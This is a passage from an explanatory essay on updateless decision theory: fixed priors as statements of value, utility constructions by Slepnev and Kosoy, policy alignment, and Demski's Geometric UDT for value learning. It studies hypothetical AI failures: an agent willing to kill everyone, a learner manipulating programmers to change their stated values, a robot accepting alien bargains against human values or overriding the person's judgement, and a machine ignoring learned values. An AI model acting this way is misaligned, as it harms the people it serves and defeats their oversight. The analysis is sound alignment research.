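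Skyrms calls this principle condition M and uses it to identify belief changes that the agent regards as learning. Ulysses violates it. He expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but even supposing that he will later put the probability of danger below 10%, he now puts it above 10%. He therefore doesn't regard the change as learning, and guards against it.

An agent that satisfies the principle can't expect its probability for a statement to move in a particular direction, because its present probability is the average of the ones it might have later. Skyrms also shows, for simple cases, that a bookmaker who never knows more than the agent can guarantee it a loss through a series of bets if and only if the agent violates the principle.

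Good's theorem holds for any belief change that satisfies the principle, as long as the theorem's other assumptions hold. An agent can therefore expect its later probabilities to guide its ordinary decisions at least as well as its present ones, even though it doesn't yet know what those later probabilities will be. This is compatible with the critic's claim that an agent must prefer its own prior to any alternative it could write down today.

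But an agent can trust its later beliefs without wanting to base its choice on them. Before Omega's toss, the agent expects to become certain of how the coin landed, and it fully trusts that certainty. It still wants to pay after tails, because it evaluates paying using the even odds it assigns before the toss. The reflection principle is about which beliefs will be accurate, but the question in counterfactual mugging is which beliefs the agent should use to choose.

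Demski therefore needs an agent to defer to its later judgement about which prior to use. He argues that we already rely on such judgements when we call Omega's coin fair. The coin lands one way or the other, so the most accurate probabilities would be 0 and 1. If even odds are still the right ones for the decision, we must be judging priors by some standard besides accuracy, and an agent can learn more about what that standard requires.

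The commenter who disputed Demski's compromise doubted that such updates are any safer, because someone could punish an agent for changing which prior it endorses. Demski was willing to assume that this doesn't happen, as long as the resulting theory still works tolerably well when it does.

The question is harder for mathematics, because Skyrms's proofs assume coherent probabilities, and an agent that is unsure of provable statements doesn't have them. A logical inductor learns only gradually to trust its future probabilities over its present ones. An early state would have to serve as the logical prior, and the inductor may not yet have learned when to defer to its future probabilities.

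## Does a fixed prior make values easier to specify?

An agent's builder must give it values as well as a prior. An updateless agent never changes the weights it gives to possible worlds, so its builder might hope to specify its values once, over a fixed set of possibilities.

### Values over a fixed set of worlds

Preferences that compare worlds keep their meaning if the list of worlds is fixed. For example, an agent that wants two worlds to contain similar amounts of chocolate can still act on that preference after it learns which one it is in. If it discarded the other world, it would have nothing to compare.

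The builder also doesn't have to say what probability an agent should give to being one copy of itself rather than another. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* discusses the best-known puzzle of this kind, Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

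Suppose that at every waking she can accept a bet that wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. Before the toss, the expected value of always accepting is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $2 = $0, because after tails she loses the dollar twice. She is therefore indifferent, just as she would be if she gave heads a probability of 1/3 and considered only the present waking. But she used only the coin's odds and the total payoffs, without having to decide how likely it is that this waking is the only one.

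The answer changes if the prize is a piece of chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number generator succeeds, with probability p. If eating two identical chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, only the chance of getting at least one matters. The generator gives her at least one with probability p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² after tails, so she is indifferent when p is about 0.38. The agent therefore avoids a disputed question about probability, but its builder has to decide how much a repeated and forgotten experience is worth.

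### The prior as a measure of caring

Dai went further and suggested that the prior itself may express what an agent cares about. His *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers four accounts of the weights on possible worlds:

1. Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
2. All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one I am in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
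4. All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much I care about each one.

Dai's main difficulty with all four accounts is that the weights look arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information, such as the choice of universal computer used to measure program length. A belief with no evidence behind it needs a defence, but a preference may not, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai therefore leaned towards the fourth account, though he also saw that it might only add another hard problem to the ones already classed as "values", where it may never be solved.

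One commenter asked why, if we can choose how much weight to give each possible world, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes well. The reply was that people don't care that way. Someone who came to believe that all possible worlds are real would probably not spend all their money on lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about simple, lawful worlds. The reply was also that changing one's prior for comfort is like changing one's utility function so that every outcome is infinitely good.

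Another criticism is that this account can protect almost any theory from evidence. *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014; Benya is Fallenstein's forum name) examines Scott Garrabrant's view that every mathematically possible world exists and none is more real than another. On this view, complicated worlds that happen to look simple greatly outnumber simple ones, so a person who sees an orderly world is probably not in a simple one. But they should act as if they were if they care much more about what happens in simple worlds.

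A commenter, kokotajlod, objected that one could defend belief in a teapot orbiting between Mars and Jupiter in the same way. In a large enough universe, some copies of us live in solar systems with such a teapot, and a believer could say that those copies matter more. If two groups of physicists used different simplicity priors and an experiment went against one of them, the losers could say they had only cared more about a different kind of world. Garrabrant accepted that no objective principle separates his case from the teapot. He compared it to morality, where he thinks killing is wrong without needing a proof that would convince everyone. He also denied favouring some worlds unfairly. With infinitely many worlds, caring about all of them equally has no meaning until someone chooses a measure, and a measure based on simplicity seemed to him the closest to equal.

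In a comment on the same post, Dai was more cautious about simplicity. A human brain holds a finite amount of information, so no one can spread their concern over possible worlds in a way that departs too far from every universal prior. An agent with a universal prior will therefore look fairly reasonable to us even if it is acting on the wrong values.

Slepnev's "logical degrees of caring" extend the fourth account to mathematics. Someone might pay a penny to protect their family if a distant digit of pi is even, and another penny to protect them if it is odd, although they know one of these cases is impossible. This shows that people can care about both cases while they don't know the digit. An agent with a fixed logical prior must keep caring about both even after it proves which one is impossible.

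### Raising the probability of a string

Slepnev had earlier proposed a way to use the universal prior to state an agent's values. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* starts from a gap in Dai's theory, which defines preferences over the execution histories of world programs. We don't know which program describes our physics, and it is hard to recognise people, or even paperclips, in the history of an arbitrary program. Slepnev's alternative has four steps:

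1. Choose a string of bits that describes something you want, such as the shape of a paperclip.
2. Write down the mathematical definition of the universal prior, which gives a probability to every finite string.
3. Make the agent's utility equal to the probability of the chosen string under that definition.
4. Run the agent with some means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection.

An agent can influence the universal prior, even though the prior is a mathematical object. The prior's definition covers all programs, including some that simulate our universe, with the agent's computer in it, and then print a description of part of what they simulated. What these programs print depends on what the agent does. If the agent covers the Earth with paperclips, more of these programs print the paperclip string, so the string has a higher probability than it would if the agent had done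 something else. The agent can't compute the universal prior, so it treats the probability as an unknown number that depends on its own choice.

Slepnev compares this agent to AIXI, an idealised agent studied by Leike and Hutter that uses a universal prior. Both would be willing to kill everyone, but Slepnev's agent probably wouldn't dismantle its own processor for the silicon, because it knows that its computer is part of the world it is trying to change. The method also allows goals other than maximising an average over worlds. For example, an agent could balance paperclips and staples by minimising |P(A) − P(B)|, where A is a paperclip string, B is a staple string and P is the universal prior.

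Commenters disputed how well the string would pick out the right things. A full physical description of a computer's memory looks nothing like the data stored in it. One commenter replied that a fairly short program could convert one into the other. Another doubted this and suggested running a simulated computer for a while, then trying to find its memory contents in the raw data. The instructions for finding and reading the memory might be longer than a description of the universe and the data together. Each extra bit of instructions halves a program's contribution to the string's probability, so the agent would care most about whatever is easiest to locate and decode, which might not be what its builder intended.

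Slepnev warned that well-meaning people might try to work out which descriptions of a brain correspond to happiness and have an AI make those strings as probable as possible. He thought the result might be better than an AI with no concern for people but would still lose many human values, and he asked readers not to build it. His method defines utility exactly without a theory of physics, but it doesn't help with choosing the string. The agent also still needs probabilities for mathematical statements, because it has to estimate how its actions affect a number it can't compute.

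### A utility function for every universe

In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy keeps the universal prior as a fixed set of weights and defines utility separately. She represents a universe as an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, x, on the grounds that any reality an agent could find itself in can be encoded this way. A utility function U gives each sequence a number within fixed limits. Its expected value is

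E(U) = ∫ U(x) dξ(x),

where ξ is the universal prior extended to infinite sequences. The agent never conditions ξ on an observation, so its uncertainty about what E(U) would be under each policy is entirely logical.

Kosoy's example is an agent that maximises gliders in the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. An agent living inside the game could simply count the gliders it is able to influence, giving less weight to later ones. Kosoy extends its values to all universes in three steps:

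1. Fix a code f that pairs every possible history of the grid with a binary sequence, including histories that break the rules of the game.
2. Given a universe x, use f to turn it back into a history of the grid, and find the cells that follow the rules.
3. Count the gliders among those cells, and subtract a penalty for cells that break the rules.

The function recognises gliders only in sequences written in this code, and a record of our universe would not be written in it. But suppose someone in our universe runs the Game of Life on a computer. A short addition to a program that simulates our physics can extract the states of the cells and print them in the code f. The universal prior also covers this extended program, so the agent has a reason to create gliders on that computer.

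Kosoy expects a good description of human values to have a similar form. In place of the Game of Life, it would use the picture of the world that people inherit or acquire in early childhood, which consists mostly of human beings, their emotions and their interactions. An agent with these values would care about anything that a short program can translate into those terms, including living people and simulated brains. The construction shows where such a picture would fit in a utility function, but someone would still have to specify the picture.

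The code f also affects the agent's choices. Switching to another code can change the weight of a history by a factor of up to about 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates between the two codes. Kosoy considers this minor, comparable to a change of universal computer. A commenter objected that evidence can correct such a factor in prediction, after at most about K mistakes, but can't correct its effect on how much the agent values something. The commenter also described a code that gives more weight to histories in which the agent does something silly, which makes the agent do it. The reply was that this is true, but that one would need an equally contrived universal computer to get the same result.

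### Exchanging weight for utility

In the comments on her post, Kosoy also considered a view she credited to Garrabrant, that the prior and the utility function are meaningful only as a product. Suppose there are two worlds, A and B. One agent gives each world a weight of 0.5 but counts every unit of benefit in B three times. Another counts benefits equally in both worlds but gives A a weight of 0.25 and B a weight of 0.75.

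| Policy | Benefit in A | Benefit in B | Value with weights 0.5 and 0.5, scales 1 and 3 | Value with weights 0.25 and 0.75, equal scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The second agent's values are always half the first agent's, so the two rank every policy the same way. In general, we can multiply the weight of each world w by any positive number c(w), divide the utilities in that world by c(w), and rescale the weights so they add up to 1. Every product P(w) · U(w, π) then changes by the same factor, so the best policy doesn't change.

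Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) traces the point to a related result by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, and mentions that researchers at MIRI sometimes call the combination of probability and utility "probutility". His example is an agent that wants to maximise love and seems to ignore all evidence that love isn't real. We could say that it gives a loveless universe almost no probability, or that it doesn't care what happens in one, because its choices are the same under both descriptions.

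A builder who fixes the prior has therefore decided part of what the agent values. In Kosoy's construction, for example, the utility function can give less weight to the distant future, but the universal prior partly undoes this. Suppose each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so that step 10,000 counts for about 2 × 10^−44 as much as the first. A program that simulates the same universe but starts its record at step 10,000 might be only 30 bits longer, which gives it about a billionth of the original program's prior weight. Step 10,000 comes first in that record and isn't discounted, so overall it counts for about a billionth as much as the first step. Kosoy concludes that the agent will care a great deal about the distant future even if its utility function gives that future little or no importance.

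One could try to separate the two factors by finding something that is equally valuable in every world. Money doesn't work, because someone who thinks hyperinflation is likely may still prefer $1 if there is no hyperinflation to $10 if there is, since the $10 would then buy almost nothing. Matolcsi's best candidate is a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, unaffected by events on Earth. If a person is indifferent between getting the planet if hyperinflation happens and getting it with a 10% chance, their probability of hyperinflation is 10%. This method works for everyday questions but fails for a question such as whether we live in a simulation, because the planet could appear inside the simulation or outside it. The method also assumes that the planet matters equally in both cases, which is a judgement about value.

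A commenter on *Policy Alignment* drew a clearer distinction, that probabilities change when an agent gets new information and an idealised utility function doesn't. This may be the best reason to treat probabilities and utilities separately in an ordinary agent. But the weights of an agent with a fixed prior don't change either, so it is even harder to say which parts of its design are beliefs.

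The exchange also means that the utility function can partly correct a prior that is a poor match for what people care about, by counting some worlds more and others less. The correction is limited because Kosoy requires utility to be bounded, since otherwise the expected values may not exist. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a world with a weight of 2^−100 cannot add more than 2^−100 to a policy's value, however much the builder wants it to count.

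If an agent's fixed prior gives a world zero weight, the agent can't correct that later. The universal prior covers only computable universes, so it gives zero weight to any universe that contains a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. One commenter under Kosoy's post wanted much stronger arguments before building in an assumption that an AI might be unable to reason its way out of. The reply was that no test could distinguish such a device from a computable one that searches for proofs in a powerful enough theory. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that people have no reason to care which device their universe contains.

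### Caring about mathematical statements

A logical prior gives weight to statements. One critic of Slepnev's proposal thought this was confused, because statements only describe mathematical structures. Someone who cares about physical worlds might also care about abstract structures, but it doesn't follow that they care about the sentences that describe them. The critic allowed that an agent could have a prior over structures and use statements to express it.

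That version would not support paying Omega after a proof that the digit is even. The axioms of arithmetic determine the digit, so it is even in every structure that satisfies them. The agent can describe the impossible case and give it a weight, but the description doesn't refer to anything the agent could benefit. A defender can reply that the weight only records how the agent's earlier self wanted it to choose. This reply is consistent, but it requires giving up the idea that the prior measures concern for things that exist.

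Learning a theorem can resemble discovering what one values, as discussed earlier, so an agent with a fixed prior may sacrifice something it provably values for something it provably doesn't. Suppose a builder defines utility as the number of paperclips if the millionth digit of pi is even, and the number of staples if it is odd. A proof that the digit is even shows that utility was always the number of paperclips. In simple situations, an agent with even odds on the digit does the right thing, because its best policy is to compute the digit and then make whichever object the definition requires. But suppose that after the agent computes that the digit is even, Omega asks it to destroy a paperclip in return for 100 staples that Omega would have supplied if the digit had been odd. By the prior, accepting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1 = 49.5, so the agent destroys the paperclip.

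Few builders would write such a definition on purpose, but Slepnev's string method defines utility by an uncomputable number, and the agent in Kosoy's framework is uncertain only about mathematics. Many proofs would give an agent with values of this kind information about what it was built to want, and a fixed logical prior limits how far the agent can act on that information.

### Whose prior should the agent use?

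If the prior is partly a statement of values, an agent built to help people should perhaps use theirs. Demski argues for this in *Policy Alignment*. He imagines a robot helping a perfectly rational person with probabilities P_H and utilities U_H. The person would like the robot to choose the action a that maximises

Σ P_H(s | a) · U_H(s), summed over all states of the world s,

where a stands for the robot's taking that action given what it knows. A robot that instead finds out U_H and maximises it by its own probabilities, P_R, may do things the person would not want. The first approach also gives the same answer however we divide the person's preferences between P_H and U_H, so the robot never has to separate them.

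Demski gives three examples in which the approaches differ. In all three, the robot knows U_H exactly and is updateless about its observations.

- **A prior with too much knowledge:** the robot starts with a million digits of pi in memory, and the person knows at most a hundred. If Omega uses one of the other digits as its coin, the robot refuses to pay, though the person would want it to.
- **A prior with too little:** the robot starts with a universal prior. Beings in a world with more prior weight than ours offer to serve human values there if the robot serves alien values here, and the robot accepts.
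- **A prior that simply differs:** a plan looks excellent by the robot's probabilities and terrible by the person's, and there is no time to test who is right. The robot carries it out.

One commenter thought the first example was backwards, because an AI that knows the digit ought to stop its owner from losing money. Demski granted that the example wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks people shouldn't pay Omega, and offered another. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take only half the contents, and otherwise puts in $10. The AI's prior includes a proof of what Omega will do, so the AI treats the amount as settled, takes everything and gets $10. Given the beliefs of a person who hasn't seen the proof, taking half is better because it earns $500.

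The commenter also asked whether an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers should refrain from buying a ticket because its owner would disapprove. Demski answers that an owner who trusts the AI's judgement about lotteries will approve of a policy of buying tickets whenever it is confident, but an owner with good reason to think it unreliable won't want it to act on that confidence. Similarly, the AI can use a better source of beliefs than the person's own if the person would defer to that source.

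Real people are not perfectly rational, which makes P_H hard to find. The AI would have to work out which of a person's beliefs are mistakes, much as it would with their desires, and it would need beliefs of its own to do so. Some of its possible policies would also be too complicated for anyone to have an opinion about. Demski still hoped that the approach might avoid the need to construct a logical prior, because the AI would use the person's own ignorance of mathematics. This works only if that ignorance amounts to a usable set of probabilities.

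Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", asked in a comment what a prior is. If it measures how real each world is, there is a correct prior, and he would want an AI to use its greater intelligence to find it. If it measures how much a person cares about each world, perhaps the AI should adopt that person's prior. Dai was so unsure of his own prior that he doubted an AI should copy any of it uncritically. Demski replied that he accepted his own proposal only as far as he accepted UDT, "which is not entirely". He saw no more reason to lock in a human prior forever than to lock in the state of a logical inductor after some finite time.

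Demski returned to the problem six years later in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Suppose we knew the correct human utility function and only had to choose a prior for an AI that follows UDT. Demski's imaginary critic says we should give it exactly our own prior, because a broader one would make it sacrifice our interests to worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one would make it turn down bargains we would welcome. But we don't know precisely what our prior is. Suppose researchers have narrowed it down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, though the AI will be able to. Suppose also that, judged by the correct one, acting on the other or on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic.

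Lizard World shows how a mixture could go wrong. If the true prior gives Lizard World no weight and the false one gives it one half, the mixture gives it one quarter. An AI that stays updateless about the mixture will refuse Omega on Earth for any lizard reward above $14,850, even after it has learned which prior is ours. With larger stakes, it could give up far more than Omega's prize. The critic concedes that the AI should update on which prior is correct.

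Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI. We are still working out which prior we would endorse, so we have none ready to copy. In his example, the utility function is already known, but choosing the wrong prior is still enough to cause a disaster. Adopting a formal prior would still require a choice. Matolcsi doubts that any formal prior captures what we ordinarily mean by probability, because each one he can think of depends on arbitrary choices, such as which universal computer to use, and may give most of its weight to simulations that someone runs to influence whoever relies on that prior.

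### Utility over events instead of worlds

All these constructions define utility for complete worlds. In a comment on Benya's post, Nesov questioned whether an agent needs to consider such worlds. He pointed out that an agent thinks and decides with something like a map, which contains a list of events and estimates of their probability and value. If two worlds fit the same map, the agent will act the same way in both, so distinguishing them adds nothing to its reasoning.

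Jeffrey and Bolker's theory provides the mathematics for this. It assigns a probability and a utility directly to each event E, and requires that splitting an event into cases leaves its utility unchanged:

U(E) = [P(E and A) · U(E and A) + P(E and not A) · U(E and not A)] / P(E).

For the walker who leaves the umbrella at home, E is the walk and A is rain. The utility of the walk is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, as before, and calculating it doesn't require a description of the rest of the universe. An agent can value people and friendships without first defining them in terms of particles, and it can add particles to its model of the world later.

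Events can also express some goals that are awkward to define over whole histories. Kosoy describes an agent that gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 otherwise. Waiting another day never seems to lower its utility, so it may never press the button. Her solution is to exclude utility functions that drop suddenly at the limit of a series of ever more similar histories. This one does, because a history in which the agent presses the button very late is almost the same as one in which it never does, but the first has a utility of 1 and the second has 0.

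An agent that values events can keep the goal, because it only needs a probability that it will eventually press the button. A program that tried to calculate the utility of a history by reading through it would never finish if the history had no presses. Suppose the agent initially gives a probability of 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. The probability that it ever presses the button is then 1/2. This falls to 1/3 after one day without a press, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. The agent can see that waiting lowers the value of its situation, which gives it a reason to press at once.

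The calculation is easy only because the probabilities follow a simple pattern. If a machine picked a random program at the start and pressed the button when that program stopped running, no general method could compute the probability of the button ever being pressed. The equation for U(E) also only requires consistency, so probability and utility remain as hard to separate as before. It doesn't determine which events an agent should be able to think about, or how the agent should value an event that involves a new concept.

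Utility over events therefore gives up the main advantage that a fixed prior seemed to offer. The agent's values are no longer defined over a complete list of possibilities that its builder fixed at the start, and they have to expand as the agent's map does. A builder who also wants a fixed prior must either anticipate every concept the agent will ever use or let the agent decide how much weight the new possibilities should have had.

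## Can an agent with a fixed prior learn what people value?

A builder who can't write down what people value might instead build an AI that learns it from evidence, for example by asking them. Researchers call this value learning. The term covers even an AI that simply trusts what people tell it, because that AI starts out unsure what they want. But learning normally means updating, and an updateless agent never changes the probabilities it uses to choose. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) shows that such an agent can learn people's values in some cases, and proposes a decision rule for the cases where it can't.

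### Rainbows and puppies

Suppose researchers have narrowed human values down to two possibilities, rainbows and puppies, and think them equally likely. A superintelligent machine will be able to tell which is right within three seconds of starting up. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, filling it with rainbows is worth nothing and filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to produce. The machine has four possible policies.

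| Policy | Expected value if only the machine's own world counts | Expected value if both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, making what people value scores highest, at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. The machine therefore acts as an updating machine would, even though it keeps its even odds. Demski first gave this calculation in reply to the commenter who proposed the two envelopes. It works for the same reason, which is that what the machine makes in one world doesn't affect how well things go in the other.

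The machine's utility function never changes either. It depends on a fact about the world, what people value, and counts rainbows or puppies accordingly. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) calls a fact a moral fact if programmers have made it relevant to the agent's values. He points out that a highly intelligent learner will have expectations about moral facts, such as whether its programmer will answer yes or no to a question. The learner may then try to influence the answer. If the utility function depended on what people value after the machine had acted, the machine could raise its score from 90 to 100 by turning puppy lovers into rainbow lovers. Demski's example avoids this by treating what people value as settled in advance.

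An agent that updates usually benefits from learning more about its values. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use Jeffrey and Bolker's theory of utility over events to prove a counterpart of Good's theorem on free information. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and neither thinks dividing it would be better than fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If each had valued a division at 0 because it was equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, then learning to tell a good division from a bad one lets them choose the good one and get 1 each.

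### Nosy hypotheses

The last column of the table covers hypotheses about values in which rainbows or puppies matter just as much in the other possible world as in the machine's own. Diffractor, who discovered the problem these hypotheses cause, called them "nosy neighbors". Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if people value rainbows (100 from each world) and nothing if they value puppies, so it averages 100. Making what people value still averages only 95, because puppies made in the puppy world are worth nothing under the rainbow hypothesis, and likewise for rainbows made in the rainbow world under the puppy hypothesis.

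UDT therefore recommends always making rainbows. In the puppy world, the machine learns within three seconds that people value puppies, but it still fills the universe with rainbows.

Evidence doesn't change this agent's choice, which depends only on its prior odds and how much it can produce. If it began with a probability of 0.6 that people value puppies, always making puppies would be worth 0.6 × 180 = 108 and always making rainbows would be worth 0.4 × 200 = 80. It would therefore make puppies even for people who love rainbows.

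A machine with milder nosiness can still learn. Suppose that things in the other world count k times as much as things in the machine's own world. In the puppy world, making puppies adds 0.5 × 90 = 45 to the policy's expected value, and making rainbows adds 0.5 × 100 × k = 50k. The machine learns as long as k is below 0.9. This limit is high only because 100 and 90 are close. If rainbows were worth 900, any k above 0.1 would stop the machine from making puppies.

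Hypotheses that people value something very easy to produce are therefore especially dangerous. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people value dust, and value it equally in every world. If they do, the machine could produce a million units of value from dust in each world. Making dust then adds 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units of expected value in every world, compared with about 50 for rainbows, so the machine makes dust everywhere.

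An updating agent would still make puppies in the puppy world, because by then it would be certain that people value them. But judged by its prior, it would do worse by looking first. Looking leads to a policy worth 95, whereas without looking it would make rainbows in both worlds, which is worth 100. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because what the agent does after one finding affects the value of the other branch. London and Mohseni likewise note that the usual guarantees about information can fail when an agent's acts change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. Before looking, the updating agent would have reason to bind itself to making rainbows, which is the familiar argument for becoming updateless.

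### How one world can describe another

At first it isn't clear how a hypothesis could be nosy. If we think of a world as a complete list of the propositions true in it, a utility function that values puppies could count the puppies at every location in that world. The machine's utility function counts puppies only if people value puppies in the world it is scoring, so it seems unable to count puppies in the rainbow world.

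Demski answers that the facts of one world can include information about another. In the puppy world, there may be a fact about what the machine would have made in the rainbow world. He calls such facts "windows to other worlds". The rainbow world doesn't have to exist for this to cause trouble, since a good proxy is enough. For example, someone in the puppy world might think through in detail what would have happened, or simulate it. If mathematical statements are true or false, then mathematics contains a description of both worlds, or at least a close approximation, and a utility function can depend on that description.

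Someone who cares about the Game of Life in the abstract, and not only about games running on computers around them, has nosy values. Kosoy's glider maximiser is similar, because its utility function depends on the gliders in every universe. Dai's original formalism allows such values, since its utility function is defined over the histories of all the world programs together.

Beliefs can produce the same effect even if people care only about their own world. Suppose that in the puppy world, Omega simulates the rainbow world and creates or destroys real puppies depending on what the machine does there. The puppy hypothesis then favours some actions in the rainbow world only because they affect puppies in the puppy world. Lizard World has this structure, since the lizards' rewards depend on what the agent does on Earth.

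Some values seem nosy, meaning that they extend to other worlds, when they only reflect uncertainty about a source that can be wrong. For example, someone might learn from a reliable machine that cows have feelings, and add that eating cows would still be wrong if the machine had malfunctioned and denied it. We can represent this with one world where cows have feelings and another where they don't, and evaluate each world only by what happens in it. By contrast, someone's values do extend to other worlds if they hope that nobody is tortured even in a world whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good.

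A designer could give nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. A commenter disliked his name for the alternative, "nice neighbors", since people with such values wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured.

Another possibility is to give every hypothesis a fixed amount of concern, so that counting other worlds means counting its own world less. This protects the machine if only one hypothesis is nosy. If the rainbow hypothesis divides its 100 equally between two worlds and the puppy hypothesis isn't nosy, making rainbows in the puppy world adds only 25, against 45 for puppies, so the machine learns what people value. But if both hypotheses are nosy and divide their concern this way, always making rainbows is worth 50 and making what people value is worth 47.5, so the limit no longer protects the machine.

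### Bargaining between branches

Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains. Each party's gain is what it gets under the agreement minus its fallback, which is what it would get without one. If any party gains nothing, the product is zero, so the solution favours outcomes that benefit every party to some extent.

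Demski had already applied this to counterfactual mugging in a footnote to *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. An agent starts with $500, and Omega makes it five offers on the usual terms, all depending on the same coin toss. Demski takes the fallback to be $0 in both branches, so the agent should maximise the product of its final sums in the two branches.

| Payments | Final sum after heads | Final sum after tails | Product |
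|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The product is largest at two payments. An ordinary UDT agent would pay all five times, because that averages $25,250, compared with $10,400 for paying twice. But it would have nothing left if the coin landed tails.

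Bargaining has the same effect as changing the odds on the coin. If the agent could pay part of an offer, the product would be largest at about two and a half payments. An agent that maximises expected value would be willing to stop there only if it gave heads a weight of 1/101 instead of one half, because at that weight another payment neither gains nor loses anything on average.

This example depends heavily on the $0 fallback. An agent that turns Omega down keeps its $500 whichever way the coin lands. If we measure gains from $500, every payment is a loss in the tails branch, so there is no deal to make and the agent never pays. Demski accepts that the paying branch gets nothing in return in a simple counterfactual mugging. He imagines the agent sometimes paying as part of a larger bargain that also benefits that branch.

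### Geometric UDT

Geometric UDT applies the same idea to uncertainty about values. Demski presents it as an explicit model of some of the ideas that Macé and colleagues put forward under the name of open-minded updatelessness. The designer first divides the agent's prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. The fallback is the policy π_b that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy

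π* = argmax over π of Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)], multiplied over all hypotheses Hᵢ.

Each factor is the expected utility that a policy adds to the fallback if Hᵢ is true. The agent still chooses a whole policy at the start, but the fallback includes what an updateful agent would have learned. Whatever people turn out to value, they should expect to do at least as well as if they had built an updateful machine.

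One updateful policy that Demski allows as the fallback is Thompson sampling, which here draws a hypothesis about values instead of an environment. Suppose that rainbows and puppies matter only in the machine's own world, and that the evidence points to the right answer 90% of the time. If people value rainbows, Thompson sampling makes rainbows with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is worth 82. If people value puppies, it is worth 73.8. Always following the evidence is worth 90 and 81 respectively. Geometric UDT picks this policy, which is better on both hypotheses.

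In the nosy example, an updateful machine makes what people value, which is worth 100 if they value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies.

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Product of the changes from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | −9,000 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | −9,000 |
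| Make what people don't value | 100 | 90 | 0 |

No policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses. The machine has a fixed capacity in each world, so it can make more rainbows in total only by making fewer puppies. The agent therefore stays with the fallback and makes puppies for people who love puppies, provided the designer adds a rule to keep to the fallback in a tie. Without that rule, the agent could equally make what people don't value, since nosy values count both worlds equally and the totals are the same.

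The agent departs from what an updateful machine would do when this better serves the values in both hypotheses. Suppose rainbows are easier to make in the puppy world, where they would be worth 300 to people who value them, and puppies would be worth 270 in the rainbow world. The other figures stay the same.

| Policy | Value if people value rainbows | Value if people value puppies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
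| Make what people value (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make each thing in the other world | 300 | 270 | 285 |
| Always make rainbows | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 360 | 180 |

Making each thing in the other world raises the values from 100 and 90 to 300 and 270. The product of the gains is 200 × 180 = 36,000, the highest available without lowering the value under either hypothesis. Ordinary UDT would also take this opportunity, but an updateful machine would miss it.

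The two kinds of UDT choose different policies if we multiply all the rainbow figures by four. Always making rainbows then averages 800 and the swap averages 735, so ordinary UDT makes only rainbows. Geometric UDT still swaps, because multiplying one hypothesis's utilities by four multiplies every policy's product by four, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

This is a substantial advantage, because it's hard to say what the factor of four means. *Moral uncertainty*, a reference page of the Effective Altruism Forum, lists as an important problem that there seems to be no principled way to compare moral theories. Demski sets rainbows at 100 and puppies at 90 because puppies are harder to maximise. This assumes that one unit of rainbow value equals one unit of puppy value, and ordinary UDT needs such an assumption to choose between them.

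The policy that Geometric UDT picks always maximises expected utility for some prior. In the example with the larger rainbow figures, the swap maximises expected utility under any prior that gives the rainbow hypothesis a probability between about 7% and 40%. Demski calls such a prior "fair" to distinguish it from the agent's honest prior, which here gives each hypothesis a probability of one half. An agent with the honest prior might completely ignore what people value despite overwhelming evidence, and the fair prior prevents this.

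### Losses and opposed hypotheses

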